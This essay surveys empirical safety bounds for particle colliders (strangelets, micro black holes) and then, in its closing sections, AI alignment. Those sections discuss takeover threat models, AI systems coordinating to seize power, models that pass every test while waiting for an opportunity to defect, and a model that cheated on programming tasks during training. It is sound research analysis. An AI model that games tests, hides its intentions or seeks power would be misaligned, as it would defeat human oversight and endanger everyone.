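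4. *The stable form has a negative charge.* Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks would give a neutral lump. Strange quarks are heavier than the other two, so a lump should contain fewer of them, which leaves it positive. Strong enough forces between the quarks could reverse this, but the same forces would tend to break the lump apart.

Jaffe and colleagues tried to estimate how likely the third condition was to be met. A strangelet as heavy as 20 protons with a charge of −1 must contain 22 strange quarks. Data from an older Brookhaven accelerator, the AGS, suggested that each extra proton or neutron in a clump makes it about 50 times rarer, and they assumed that each strange quark makes it another five times rarer. Multiplying these factors gives about one such strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions, or a 2 × 10⁻³⁵ chance of producing one over RHIC's lifetime. They considered even this an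 overestimate, because they had assumed that the particles in a clump always merge into strange matter.

The models also predicted that strangelets would be harder to make at RHIC than at older, less energetic machines. Experiments at one of these, the AGS, had found none in about a billion collisions. Together, the prediction and the result were reassuring, but RHIC would make 200 times as many collisions, so the searches alone could not show that it was safe.

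RHIC later provided better evidence. Ellis and colleagues report that the particles it produced fitted a simple model in which the collision behaves like a hot gas. In this model the ingredients of a strangelet become scarcer as the energy rises, so the LHC should produce strangelets even less often than RHIC, if they exist at all. This evidence helped with the decision about the LHC, but it could not have informed the decision to start RHIC, because it came from running RHIC.

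### Slow debris and fast debris

The committee did not want to rely on theory alone, so it looked for natural collisions that could have made strangelets. It chose the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it and has iron in its surface rocks. Over the Moon's lifetime, cosmic-ray iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei there about 10²⁸ times at AGS energies or above. That is about 10¹⁷ times the number of collisions planned for RHIC, and they have not turned the Moon into strange matter.

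But Dar and colleagues explained a flaw in the comparison. When two identical cars crash head-on at the same speed, the wreckage stays roughly where it is. When a moving car hits a parked one, the wreckage slides forward. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there could be almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, so a strangelet made in the middle of that collision would shoot into the ground at nearly the speed of light.

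A fast strangelet would probably not survive a collision. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets are about as fragile as ordinary nuclei, which tend to break when they hit another nucleus at more than about a tenth of the speed of light. A strangelet made on the Moon might therefore shatter before it could stop, while one made at RHIC could come to rest in the surrounding equipment and begin to grow. In that case, the Moon would have survived even if RHIC were deadly.

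The committee thought this unlikely. Theory suggested that strangelets would form mainly among the fragments of the original nuclei, and on the Moon the fragments of the struck nucleus move slowly, so some strangelets would stop intact. Jaffe and colleagues called the assumption that strangelets form only at rest in the exact centre of the collision "bizarre". Dar and colleagues did not expect it to be true either, but they wanted a bound that would hold even if it were.

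### Collisions in free space

Physicists found a natural test of RHIC's safety in collisions between cosmic rays. Occasionally two heavy nuclei with nearly equal energies meet almost head-on in space, much as they do in a collider. A strangelet from such a collision would be slow enough to survive. The galaxy's magnetic field would trap it, thin interstellar gas would stop it within about five million years, and it would eventually end up in the gas that forms a new star. It would then consume the star, releasing enough energy to look like a supernova.

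Let *p* be the chance that a single gold collision at RHIC makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues estimated how often suitable collisions occur in space, added them up over ten billion years, and multiplied by the volume of gas that forms a star like the Sun. An average star would then contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets. A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, so strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars per year in each galaxy over those ten billion years.

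Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy per thousand years. Dar and colleagues assumed that they would notice if a new kind of explosion raised this rate by half, or 0.0025 per year, so *p* must be below 0.0025 / (2.5 × 10¹⁶) = 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the risk over ten years. If strangelets consume stars too slowly to cause an explosion, the bound comes from the extra light this would produce, and in the most pessimistic case it is 100 times weaker.

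The same method works less well for more powerful colliders, because cosmic rays become rarer as their energy rises. For the lead collisions planned at the LHC, at about 30 times RHIC's energy, Dar and colleagues found a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller. That would put the ten-year bound at roughly one in a thousand, and they advised improving it. Accepting iron collisions as a substitute for lead would strengthen the bound by about 11 orders of magnitude, but doing so depends on a theory of how strangelets form.

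### How the bounds could fail

Jaffe and colleagues accepted that the bound from the supernova count "evaporates" if strangelets last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but far less than the millions of years a star takes to form. A strangelet made at RHIC would then have time to stop and start growing, while one made in space would decay harmlessly. A short lifetime does not weaken the lunar argument, because the strangelet would have as much time to grow on the Moon as on Earth. For neither bound to apply, a strangelet would have to form only at rest in the centre of the collision and also have a lifetime in the right range.

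In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and found more ways the bounds could fail. If only collisions between two gold-like nuclei make dangerous strangelets, the Moon's survival gives no bound, however fast the debris moves. Strangelets drifting through space meet mostly hydrogen, and absorbing it might make them harmless, whereas on Earth they would absorb heavier nuclei and grow. Kent thought the weakest point was the assumed speed at which strangelets break up. The bound depends on the cube of that speed, so if they break up at a twentieth of the speed of light instead of a tenth, the bound is eight times weaker.

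Jaffe and colleagues answered that assumptions chosen to defeat the bounds do not make a disaster any more likely. They are right, but their answer makes the safety argument depend on theory again. They conceded that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk.

The lunar bounds depend heavily on which collisions count as similar to RHIC's. The table gives the committee's four cases, with bounds for ten years of running RHIC. The second column shows how many dangerous strangelets would have come to rest intact on the Moon if RHIC were expected to make one, according to the first version's figures.

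| Lunar collisions that count as similar | Strangelets expected on the Moon | Bound, first version | Bound, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energies | 5 billion | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energies | 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold-like on iron, AGS energies | 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold-like on iron, RHIC energies | 0.1 | None | None |

Each bound in the first version is one divided by the number in the second column. The second version's bounds are ten times smaller because the committee allowed for strangelets that would break up at RHIC as well as on the Moon. The last row is closest to RHIC's actual conditions but gives no bound. The committee took the first row most seriously because it expected strangelets to form more easily at low energies and considered iron a reasonable substitute for gold.

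Busza and colleagues said the two middle rows left "a comfortable margin of error", wording the committee later withdrew. Even the supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows for 120 expected deaths.

### What the Moon's survival can rule out

In a note added to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* in 2015, Kent guessed at how the committee became comfortable with a bound of one in 10,000. The second row of the table shows that if RHIC were practically certain to make a dangerous strangelet, about 10,000 of them should have come to rest on the Moon. The chance that the Moon would have escaped them all is vanishingly small. The committee could naturally have concluded from the Moon's survival that RHIC was extremely safe.

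But this rules out only a near-certain disaster, and a much smaller risk would still be unacceptable. When rare events happen independently and N are expected, the chance that none happens is e⁻ᴺ, where e is about 2.718. If the risk at RHIC is lower, N is lower too, and because N is in the exponent, the Moon's chance of survival rises very quickly.

| Risk of disaster at RHIC | Strangelets expected on the Moon | Chance that the Moon survives |
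|---|---|---|
| Practically certain | 10,000 | About 10⁻⁴³⁴³ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 3,300 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

If the risk were one in 10,000, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size. Someone who thought a risk of zero and a risk of one in 10,000 equally likely before learning that the Moon had survived should still give the higher figure a probability of about 27%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the Moon's survival rules out only risks above about one in 3,300, which makes the stated bound too low by a factor of three.

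Dar and colleagues made a similar slip when they wrote that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is how long RHIC would take, on average, to produce one strangelet if *p* were as high as the bound allows. The chance that it had destroyed the Earth by then would be about 63%. The exponent matters less for the bound itself, because the bound comes from the rate of explosions across many galaxies rather than the survival of a single object. If *p* were well above the bound, astronomers should see the extra explosions. The doubts about the bound concern the physics of strangelets.

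### Evidence that only survivors can see

The cosmic-ray argument has another problem, which is most serious for vacuum decay. Hut and Rees inferred from our existence that no bubble had reached us. But however common such bubbles were, only people they had not reached could be there to observe anything. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, call this bias in the evidence an observation selection effect. They argue that our survival is compatible with vacuum decay sterilizing a typical region of space every 10,000 years, because the Earth might have been extraordinarily lucky.

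One remedy for this bias is to look at objects whose destruction would have left observers alive. Strangelets or black holes have not consumed any of the other planets in the solar system, or the planets that astronomers have seen passing in front of other stars, and many stars have survived for more than ten billion years. The supernova count is also largely free of the bias, since an exploding star in another galaxy would not kill anyone here. The Moon's survival is weaker evidence, because Dar and colleagues expected a runaway conversion of a planet to end like a supernova, and if that had happened to the Moon, there would probably be nobody on Earth to notice.

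This remedy fails for vacuum decay because the bubble travels at the speed of light, so no one could see it destroy another planet before it reached them. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

Suppose catastrophes strike at random, on average once every τ years in any given place. The chance that a place is still intact after a time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, few places last long enough for observers to appear on planets that formed late, so nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. If τ is long, observers on late planets are common. The Earth's late formation is therefore evidence that catastrophes are rare. Not every survivor would see this evidence, since some would live on planets that formed early.

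Tegmark and Bostrom estimated how many habitable planets formed at each time t in the universe's history, then multiplied by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes, to get the formation dates that observers should expect for their planets. They did not need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because that delay reduces the number of surviving observers by the same proportion on early and late planets. Only about 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth if τ were 2.5 billion years, and only about 0.1% would if it were 1.1 billion years. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike less than once in a billion years.

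They inferred from the committee's report that nature would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Dividing their bound for natural catastrophes, one in a billion per year, by 1,000 gives a bound of 10⁻¹² per year for accelerators.

The correction seems sound, although it depends on a model of planet formation and assumes a constant rate of catastrophes. Tegmark and Bostrom thought better modelling would change the result only modestly. The factor of 1,000 is more open to doubt, because it assumes that natural collisions are equivalent to the collider's. That assumption is reasonable for vacuum decay, but it may be false for a short-lived strangelet that is dangerous only when it forms at rest. If it is false, the figure of 10⁻¹² does not apply.

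### Why there is no such record for AI

Physicists could use natural events as the test only if those events resembled the experiment in whatever made it dangerous. The events also had to be common enough for physicists to set a low upper limit on the risk, and any disaster had to leave evidence that someone could survive to see. Even for colliders, which repeat a simple, well-understood process, a difference in the speed of the debris was enough to put the comparison in doubt.

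Advanced AI does not meet even the first requirement. No natural process builds and trains such systems, so there are no past cases from which to calculate how often they cause disaster. The closest thing to a natural record would be AI built by other civilizations. Tegmark and Bostrom include a hostile race of space-colonizing robots among the catastrophes their argument covers, and the Earth's late formation suggests that such robots rarely sterilize planets. But we cannot infer from this how often a civilization that builds advanced AI loses control of it, because nobody knows whether any other civilization has built it. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bounds do not generally cover disasters that become possible only after people develop a particular technology.

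## Combining several safety arguments: black holes and the LHC

Marburger's committee found black holes the easiest of its three problems. In 1999 it made a rough estimate of the gravity between nuclei colliding at RHIC. This gravity was too weak to form a black hole by so many orders of magnitude that the committee thought it "pointless" to refine the estimate. It called a collider powerful enough to be even remotely dangerous "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) traces what later happened to this assurance.

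The estimate assumed that space has three dimensions. In 2001 Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas, and separately Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg, worked out what the LHC could produce if space has more. In some theories, gravity seems weak because it spreads into extra dimensions too small for anyone to have noticed. Gravity would then be far stronger at distances shorter than the size of those dimensions, and the LHC might make a black hole as often as once a second.

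CERN asked a new panel to look at the problem. In its 2003 report, the panel accepted that the LHC would make black holes if these theories were right, but argued that the black holes would vanish almost immediately. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes lose mass by giving off radiation, and that the smallest are the hottest and shrink fastest. The panel concluded that black holes did not present "a conceivable risk".

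CERN's safety case had rested solely on black holes evaporating through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. In 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that the radiation's existence "remains an open question". Unruh did not mean that the LHC was dangerous, and later said that physics would "really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate.

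In 2007 CERN set up another safety group, and one of its members, Michelangelo Mangano, spent nine months with Giddings on a longer analysis of the black hole risk. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) kept evaporation as the first safety argument, then considered what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate.

Johnson describes this history as "a repeating pattern of retreat and refortification". That description fits the 1999 assurance, which failed within two years because of an assumption that hardly anyone had thought to question. It fits the 2008 analysis less well, because that analysis kept the 2003 argument and added to it.

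### Why a black hole should decay

Giddings and Mangano admit that Hawking's original derivation depends on assumptions that seem invalid, because it uses waves of such high frequency that known physics may not apply to them. But physicists have since reached the same result by several methods that avoid this problem.

A more general argument is that, in quantum mechanics, a particle will decay unless a conservation law forbids it. The electron, for example, is stable because no lighter particle could carry away its electric charge. Ordinary particles could carry away every property of a black hole made from them, so the black hole should decay. Giddings and Mangano expect this to take about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

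Mangano gives a related argument in his talk slides, *Black Holes at the LHC*. If two quarks can turn into a black hole, a symmetry of known physics implies that the black hole can turn back into two quarks. But he asks how anyone knows that this symmetry holds in a quantum theory of gravity, and notes that physicists do not understand what happens to information when a black hole evaporates. He thought it worth working out what a stable black hole would do, partly because the public, judges and members of parliament were asking.

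### Charged black holes

Most black holes at the LHC would start out with an electric charge, because the quarks that form them are charged. Any charged particle loses energy as it passes through matter. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop a black hole with a single unit of charge and a mass below about 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV), where 1 TeV is about the mass of a thousand protons. The Sun would stop even one heavier than 100 TeV, and the LHC could not make one heavier than 14 TeV. If such black holes were stable and dangerous, cosmic rays would have been depositing them in the Earth and the Sun for billions of years.

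This argument does not cover neutral black holes. A neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity and would hit about one particle on its way through the Earth. Black holes made by cosmic rays would therefore pass straight through, much as fast strangelets might fail to stop intact on the Moon. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a few of its black holes might move at less than 11 kilometres per second, too slowly to escape the Earth's gravity.

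A charged black hole could become neutral through Schwinger discharge. Its intense electric field would create pairs of oppositely charged particles, and the black hole would absorb the ones that cancelled its charge. But this process relies on much the same quantum principles as evaporation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes discharge but do not evaporate. They could not rule one out, because discharge happens entirely outside the black hole's horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing returns, while evaporation involves both sides of it.

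### How fast a neutral black hole would grow

A stable, neutral black hole trapped in the Earth would not immediately suck in the planet. It would be much smaller than an atomic nucleus and would have to swallow matter a particle at a time. Giddings and Mangano wrote its growth as

dM/dt = π × r² × ρ × v

Here M is the mass of the black hole, ρ is the density of the matter around it and v is its speed through that matter. The capture radius r is the distance within which the black hole can pull matter in. Electrical forces hold the nuclei in rock in place, so the black hole can capture a nucleus only where its gravity is stronger than those forces.

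The capture radius depends on the extra dimensions. Gravity is unusually strong within a certain distance of the black hole, called the crossover distance, and as weak as usual beyond it. The more extra dimensions there are, the smaller they have to be, and the shorter the crossover distance. If spacetime has six dimensions, including time, the extra ones could have a radius of about half a millimetre. With eight, the radius is about a hundredth of a nanometre, smaller than an atom, so the black hole would have to grow mostly through ordinary gravity.

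Giddings and Mangano made the most pessimistic assumption wherever they were unsure. They assumed that a black hole would grow at the fastest rate inside the Earth, for example by treating rock as a liquid that flows freely into it. They assumed the slowest rate inside dense stars, because they planned to use the survival of those stars as evidence of safety.

| Dimensions of spacetime | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
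|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 300,000 years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 billion to more than 80 billion years, depending on mass | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 to 11 | About 100 billion years | About 10 million years (neutron star) |

The 300,000-year figure is for the fastest-growing five-dimensional case that measurements of gravity still allowed. The Sun has about five billion years left, so in seven or more dimensions it would destroy the Earth before the black hole did. In five or six dimensions, the times are long by human standards but, as Giddings and Mangano wrote, "too short to provide comfortable constraints".

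If the crossover distance is below about 20 nanometres, black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth during the Sun's lifetime. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, they would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see. The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies whatever the distance is.

### Dense stars as the test

A white dwarf is the remnant of a star, with about the mass of the Sun packed into a ball the size of the Earth. Its survival is evidence of safety only if cosmic rays can make black holes there, the star would stop those black holes, and they would then consume the star in less time than it has existed.

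A strong magnetic field drains energy from incoming cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano considered only white dwarfs with weak fields. They also allowed for the cosmic rays all being iron nuclei, which would make fewer black holes because each nucleus divides its energy among 56 protons and neutrons. Even on their most pessimistic assumptions, a white dwarf would acquire more than 100 black holes in 50 million years. If 100 are expected, the chance of getting none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. So a white dwarf, unlike the Moon, could not have survived by luck if black holes form at the rate the theories predict.

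White dwarfs are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. A black hole passing through the centre of a white dwarf with the Sun's mass would cross about 13 × 10¹⁵ grams of matter per square centimetre. The heaviest six-dimensional black hole that the LHC could make would need half of that to stop, and a five-dimensional one would need much less. Once stopped, a black hole would grow about 19,000 times faster in the white dwarf than in the Earth. So if a white dwarf has lasted 100 million years with such black holes inside it, the Earth should last about two trillion years.

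Giddings and Mangano named eight suitable white dwarfs, half of them at least a billion years old. The oldest, at about 2.5 billion years, is less certain than the others because another measurement gives it a lower mass.

One possible gap in the white dwarf argument is that matter falling into a black hole gives off radiation. If the radiation pushed back hard enough on the matter still falling in, a white dwarf might survive much longer with a black hole inside. Giddings and Mangano found good reasons to think this would not happen, but said they could not be certain. They added that the effect would be more likely in the Earth, where it would also slow the black hole's growth.

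Neutron stars offer a second test. They are so dense that they would stop a black hole almost immediately, but their magnetic fields are usually too strong for cosmic rays to reach them with enough energy. Giddings and Mangano found two ways around this problem. Many neutron stars orbit a companion star, and cosmic rays that hit the companion could make neutral black holes that pass through the magnetic field. Neutrinos, which have no charge, could also reach the neutron star directly. But the first mechanism works less well if cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, and in 2008 nobody had measured the neutrinos needed for the second. Giddings and Mangano therefore treated neutron stars as strong but not conclusive additional evidence.

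### Plaga's objection

Seven weeks after the analysis came out, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga posted a paper arguing that some risk remained. Johnson describes his two objections. The first used a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which small black holes evaporate much more slowly than Hawking's theory predicts. Plaga argued that such a black hole might grow quickly inside the Earth and release the energy of 12 megatons of TNT every second, yet leave white dwarfs intact. If so, we could learn nothing about the danger to the Earth from the survival of white dwarfs.

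Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days. They said that Plaga had applied a formula inconsistently and that his scenario looked implausible, but two of their arguments were only a sentence long. Plaga denied the inconsistency. Casadio and Harms later argued in a paper with Sergio Fabi that black holes in their kind of model could not grow catastrophically at the LHC. This counts heavily against the first objection, because Casadio and Harms knew the model best.

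The second objection was to Giddings and Mangano's assumption that the lightest black hole that can form has at least three times the Planck mass. The Planck mass is the mass at which gravity becomes strong, and in these theories it is at least about 1 TeV. Plaga answered that physicists cannot reliably predict what happens below three times the Planck mass, and that black holes lighter than this might pass through white dwarfs. The reply did not address this, and Johnson found no later answer from CERN.

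Giddings and Mangano's own formula suggests that the assumption matters. If black holes can form at one Planck mass, a black hole of a given mass could form even if the Planck mass were three times higher than they allowed. Gravity would then be weaker, and a six-dimensional black hole would need about 19 times as much matter to stop it. One of 7 TeV would need about 12 × 10¹⁵ grams per square centimetre, which a white dwarf can just provide. One of 14 TeV would need about 120 × 10¹⁵, but a white dwarf 1.2 times as heavy as the Sun provides only 38 × 10¹⁵.

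Giddings and Mangano considered a 14 TeV black hole an unrealistic extreme for the LHC, and neutron stars would stop even black holes that heavy. The objection therefore doesn't show that the LHC is dangerous, but it means the safety argument for the heaviest black holes must rely on neutron stars, where the evidence is less certain than for white dwarfs. As Plaga pointed out, the formula may also fail for black holes so close to the Planck mass.

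### Whether the layers are independent

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg praise the structure of the analysis. They divide it into three arguments: black holes decay, black holes cannot shed their charge, and the survival of dense stars limits how fast black holes can grow. The second and third arguments each provide some assurance if the one before is wrong.

How much protection this gives depends on whether the arguments would fail together. As an invented example, suppose each of the three arguments has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. But the failure of the first might show that physicists misunderstand black holes, which would make the others less trustworthy. If the second then had a one-in-two chance of being wrong, and the third a one-in-ten chance, the chance that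 all three are wrong would be 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/10, or one in 20,000.

Mangano calls the four conditions for danger "independently-unlikely": large extra dimensions, black holes within the LHC's reach, no decay, and loss of charge. The last two are clearly not independent, although the connection may make the argument stronger. If whatever prevented evaporation also prevented Schwinger discharge, black holes would stay charged, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays. The worry is that an error in quantum theory that nobody has imagined might stop evaporation but still allow discharge. A black hole might also become neutral in some other way, such as by swallowing electrons.

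The argument from dense stars is more independent of the other two. To grow large, a black hole must attract matter from far outside its horizon, where its pull follows well-tested physics. Many errors would affect the Earth and the stars alike. If black holes grow faster than Giddings and Mangano thought, they would have destroyed white dwarfs sooner, so the survival of those stars would be even better evidence of safety. An error is dangerous mainly if it affects the Earth and the stars differently, as in Plaga's first objection, or if it means that stars do not catch black holes, as in his second.

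Still, Giddings and Mangano made all three arguments in one paper, and the arguments share assumptions about how black holes form. The two physicists did not give a probability of disaster, and it is hard to see how they could have. As Michael Peskin, a physicist at Stanford, pointed out in APS Physics, no theory leads to the disaster. Predicting it requires a series of guesses about how current theories might be wrong, and nobody knows how to assign probabilities to those guesses.

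### What running the LHC has shown

In August 2008 John Ellis, a physicist in CERN's safety group (LSAG), told colleagues that the way to end the argument was to get the LHC working. "Within a few weeks time", he said, "we will know that LSAG was right". The LHC started in September, but according to Johnson, a faulty electrical connection soon damaged 53 of its magnet units. This delayed the first collisions until late 2009. The collision energy reached 8 TeV during the first run, 13 TeV in 2015 and 13.6 TeV in 2022, slightly below the 14 TeV of the original design.

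The Earth's survival is good evidence against the fastest disasters. Plaga's scenario included something like a major nuclear explosion near the collider, and no such explosion has happened. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist who campaigned against the LHC, calculated that the world might end slightly more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. The LHC has never quite reached full energy, but it came close more than a decade ago.

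Johnson pointed out the following year, in criticizing Ellis's prediction, that our survival so far cannot rule out a slower disaster. If a black hole would take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth, people should expect to see nothing unusual yet, even if one were growing beneath them. The case for dismissing a slow disaster still rests on the argument made before the LHC started.

Physicists at the LHC have also searched for microscopic black holes and found none. An evaporating black hole should be easy to notice, because it would burst into a spray of many kinds of particles in similar proportions. The lack of such sprays makes the first condition for a disaster, that extra dimensions put black holes within the LHC's reach, less likely to hold. But a stable black hole would not produce a spray. If it was also neutral, it would leave the detector unseen, and physicists would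 notice only missing energy.

A more powerful collider would need a new analysis, because it could make heavier black holes, which are harder for stars to stop. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, did one for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy. They recalculated how many stable black holes it would make and what fraction the Earth would trap, and considered additional ways such black holes might form in nature. They ruled out the charged ones.

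## Using weaker AI systems as the test

Advanced AI has no natural precedent to study, so researchers who want evidence before anyone builds a dangerous system mostly study systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. They look at how these systems fail, try to correct the failures, and extrapolate to stronger systems. The weak version of the argument for building depends on this method. The extrapolation is useful only if it extends to the first critical try, the first time an AI system could take control if it tried.

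### When a first critical try exists

The phrase "first critical try" can make AI sound more unusual than it is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because anyone who wrongly assumes it isn't poisoned won't get to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, since poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get very difficult things, such as the Moon landing, right the first time by practising in similar situations where less is at stake. Having only one try is alarming if failure is reasonably likely and practice can't make it much less likely.

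Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. Until AI systems have this advantage, people are safe because a takeover attempt would fail, but afterwards they are safe only if the systems choose not to make one. Carlsmith distinguishes four forms of the advantage.

| Advantage | What it means | How people might avoid it |
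|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system could take over without help from other AI systems | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
| Coordination | A group of AI systems could take over together, and its members are able to coordinate | Rely less on AI to restrain other AI, and deny the systems private channels of communication |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if many AI systems sought power at around the same time, even without coordinating | Very hard, because blocking communication is not enough |
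| Long-term correlation | People would lose control if many AI systems sought power over a long period, even without coordinating | Notice and correct each case before the next one |

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent any single AI system from ever having a unilateral advantage, and that they should try. But they might need very capable AI systems to restrain other very capable ones. For example, it may take a superhuman security system to stop a superhuman hacker. If the defenders sided with the attacker, the whole group might be able to take over. The AI systems might have no way to conspire, and simpler tools that people can check could do part of the defending. Still, Carlsmith expects some group of AI systems to gain a coordination advantage eventually if development continues unabated.

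AI systems that never communicate might still try to seize power at the same time. A war could make it easier for all of them, or one system's attempt could prompt others to join in. A developer who examines one model at a time learns little about this risk. People also may not know when the first critical try is happening, and if it goes well, another may soon follow with a more powerful system.

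### Replacing one leap with many steps

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) is a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It takes their central argument to be that an AI system's good behaviour in training is poor evidence of what it will do once it is far more intelligent. On this argument, developers train the system on tasks they can grade, in situations where it cannot cause a disaster, but it later has options that never came up in training, such as replacing people with puppets that praise it.

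The reply proposes to make the leap in smaller steps. Suppose developers have an AI system that reliably follows instructions on research projects that would take a human expert 12 months. They ask it to build a system they can trust with 24-month projects, then ask the new system to build its own successor, and so on. No system has to align one vastly smarter than itself, and the labour available for checking grows with the difficulty of the work.

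This requires weaker systems to judge stronger ones. Many 12-month systems could share the work of grading one 24-month system. They could also ask it to forecast past events without showing it the outcomes, which would let them grade work they could not have done themselves.

But people can't check whether a new AI system is trustworthy against known answers, as they can with historical forecasts. Commenters on the post raised this objection. Software can catch a model that cheats on a programming task by altering the test, but it is much harder to tell whether alignment research makes the next system safer or helps it escape oversight. The defence in the reply is that people only have to align the first system in the chain, whose work they can still evaluate.

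The two sides disagree about how the risk of failure changes from one generation of AI systems to the next. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of producing an untrustworthy successor without anyone noticing. The chance that ten generations in a row succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the chance of failure instead halves with each generation, because trustworthy systems get better at building trustworthy successors, all ten succeed about 90% of the time. Supporters of the reply expect this kind of improvement. Critics expect the work to become harder to check, in which case the chance of success could be well below 60%.

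The reply concludes that an AI takeover is plausible and that the book's arguments are compatible with a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%. This disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, but it gives developers little reason to feel safe.

### Catching failures and trying again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes an approach that relies more openly on trial and error. The title refers to the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model, then audit it with many methods at once, such as examining its internal workings and giving it opportunities to misbehave. If they find signs of misalignment (goals they did not intend the model to have), they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They release the model only when it passes, and they keep monitoring it afterwards.

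Anthropic does not expect any one method to be reliable, but it argues that about half a dozen together could catch any dangerous misalignment in a system of roughly human-expert ability. As a small example, the company reports that partly trained versions of its Claude 3.7 model cheated on programming tasks to get a higher score, and that adjusting the training partly fixed the problem.

Anthropic reported essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught, and offered this as evidence that detection is feasible. Millions of people use these models, which should expose some of the failures that tests miss. But a model that passes every test and then waits for an opportunity nobody has yet given it would not appear in this record. The record is therefore weaker evidence against this kind of misbehaviour than against misbehaviour that does not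 wait.

Anthropic also acknowledges that every retry puts some selection pressure on the tests, so after enough rounds developers may end up with a misaligned model that is good at passing them. It thinks an excellent set of tests might withstand thousands of rounds, while a set of two or three tests might fail after a handful of rounds.

Repeated failure is worrying even if the tests don't get worse. Suppose they catch 95% of misaligned models and never reject a good one. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 5% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If nine in ten attempts do, that share rises to about 31%. A developer who has failed many times before getting a pass should therefore suspect that misalignment is common, and trust the pass less.

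Researchers can check the tests by training misaligned models on purpose, which they call model organisms. Because they know what is wrong with such a model, they can see whether a test finds it. Anthropic wants expert teams to build models that get past all the bumpers. A team that succeeds has found a weakness, but a failed attempt is only indirect evidence of safety, since there are many misaligned models the team did not think to build. Anthropic expects the approach to become less reliable once AI systems are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because those systems could find ways past the bumpers that no human team would try. It hopes to have trustworthy AI systems to help with the research by then.

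### The situation nobody can rehearse

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a system only in situations where it has no real chance of taking over, but they need it to behave well in situations where it has one. They cannot check this directly without risking a takeover.

This might not be so hard on its own. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one. But he lists five things that make the problem harder with AI:

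- People may be unable to tell whether a system is behaving well even in a safe test, for example if its work is too complicated to follow.
- They may see that it is behaving badly and not know how to train it to behave better.
- They cannot produce some of the situations they would like to test, such as a world in which someone really has cured cancer.
- The system may be working against them.
- They do not understand how it thinks.

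As AI systems improve, the need for evidence about their dangers grows and safe tests become scarcer. People can safely chat with a weak model, but a conversation with a superhuman manipulator might be dangerous. A system that is good enough at hacking might be unsafe to run on any ordinary computer network.

Carlsmith thinks researchers are far better placed to study AI behaviour than human behaviour. They can test the same model in an enormous number of situations, change one detail at a time, and retrain it to see what difference that makes. He suggests that AI systems may soon be tested much more extensively than people are for even the most sensitive jobs. This would be an advantage if the systems' behaviour in safe situations reflects the same motives that would guide them in dangerous ones.

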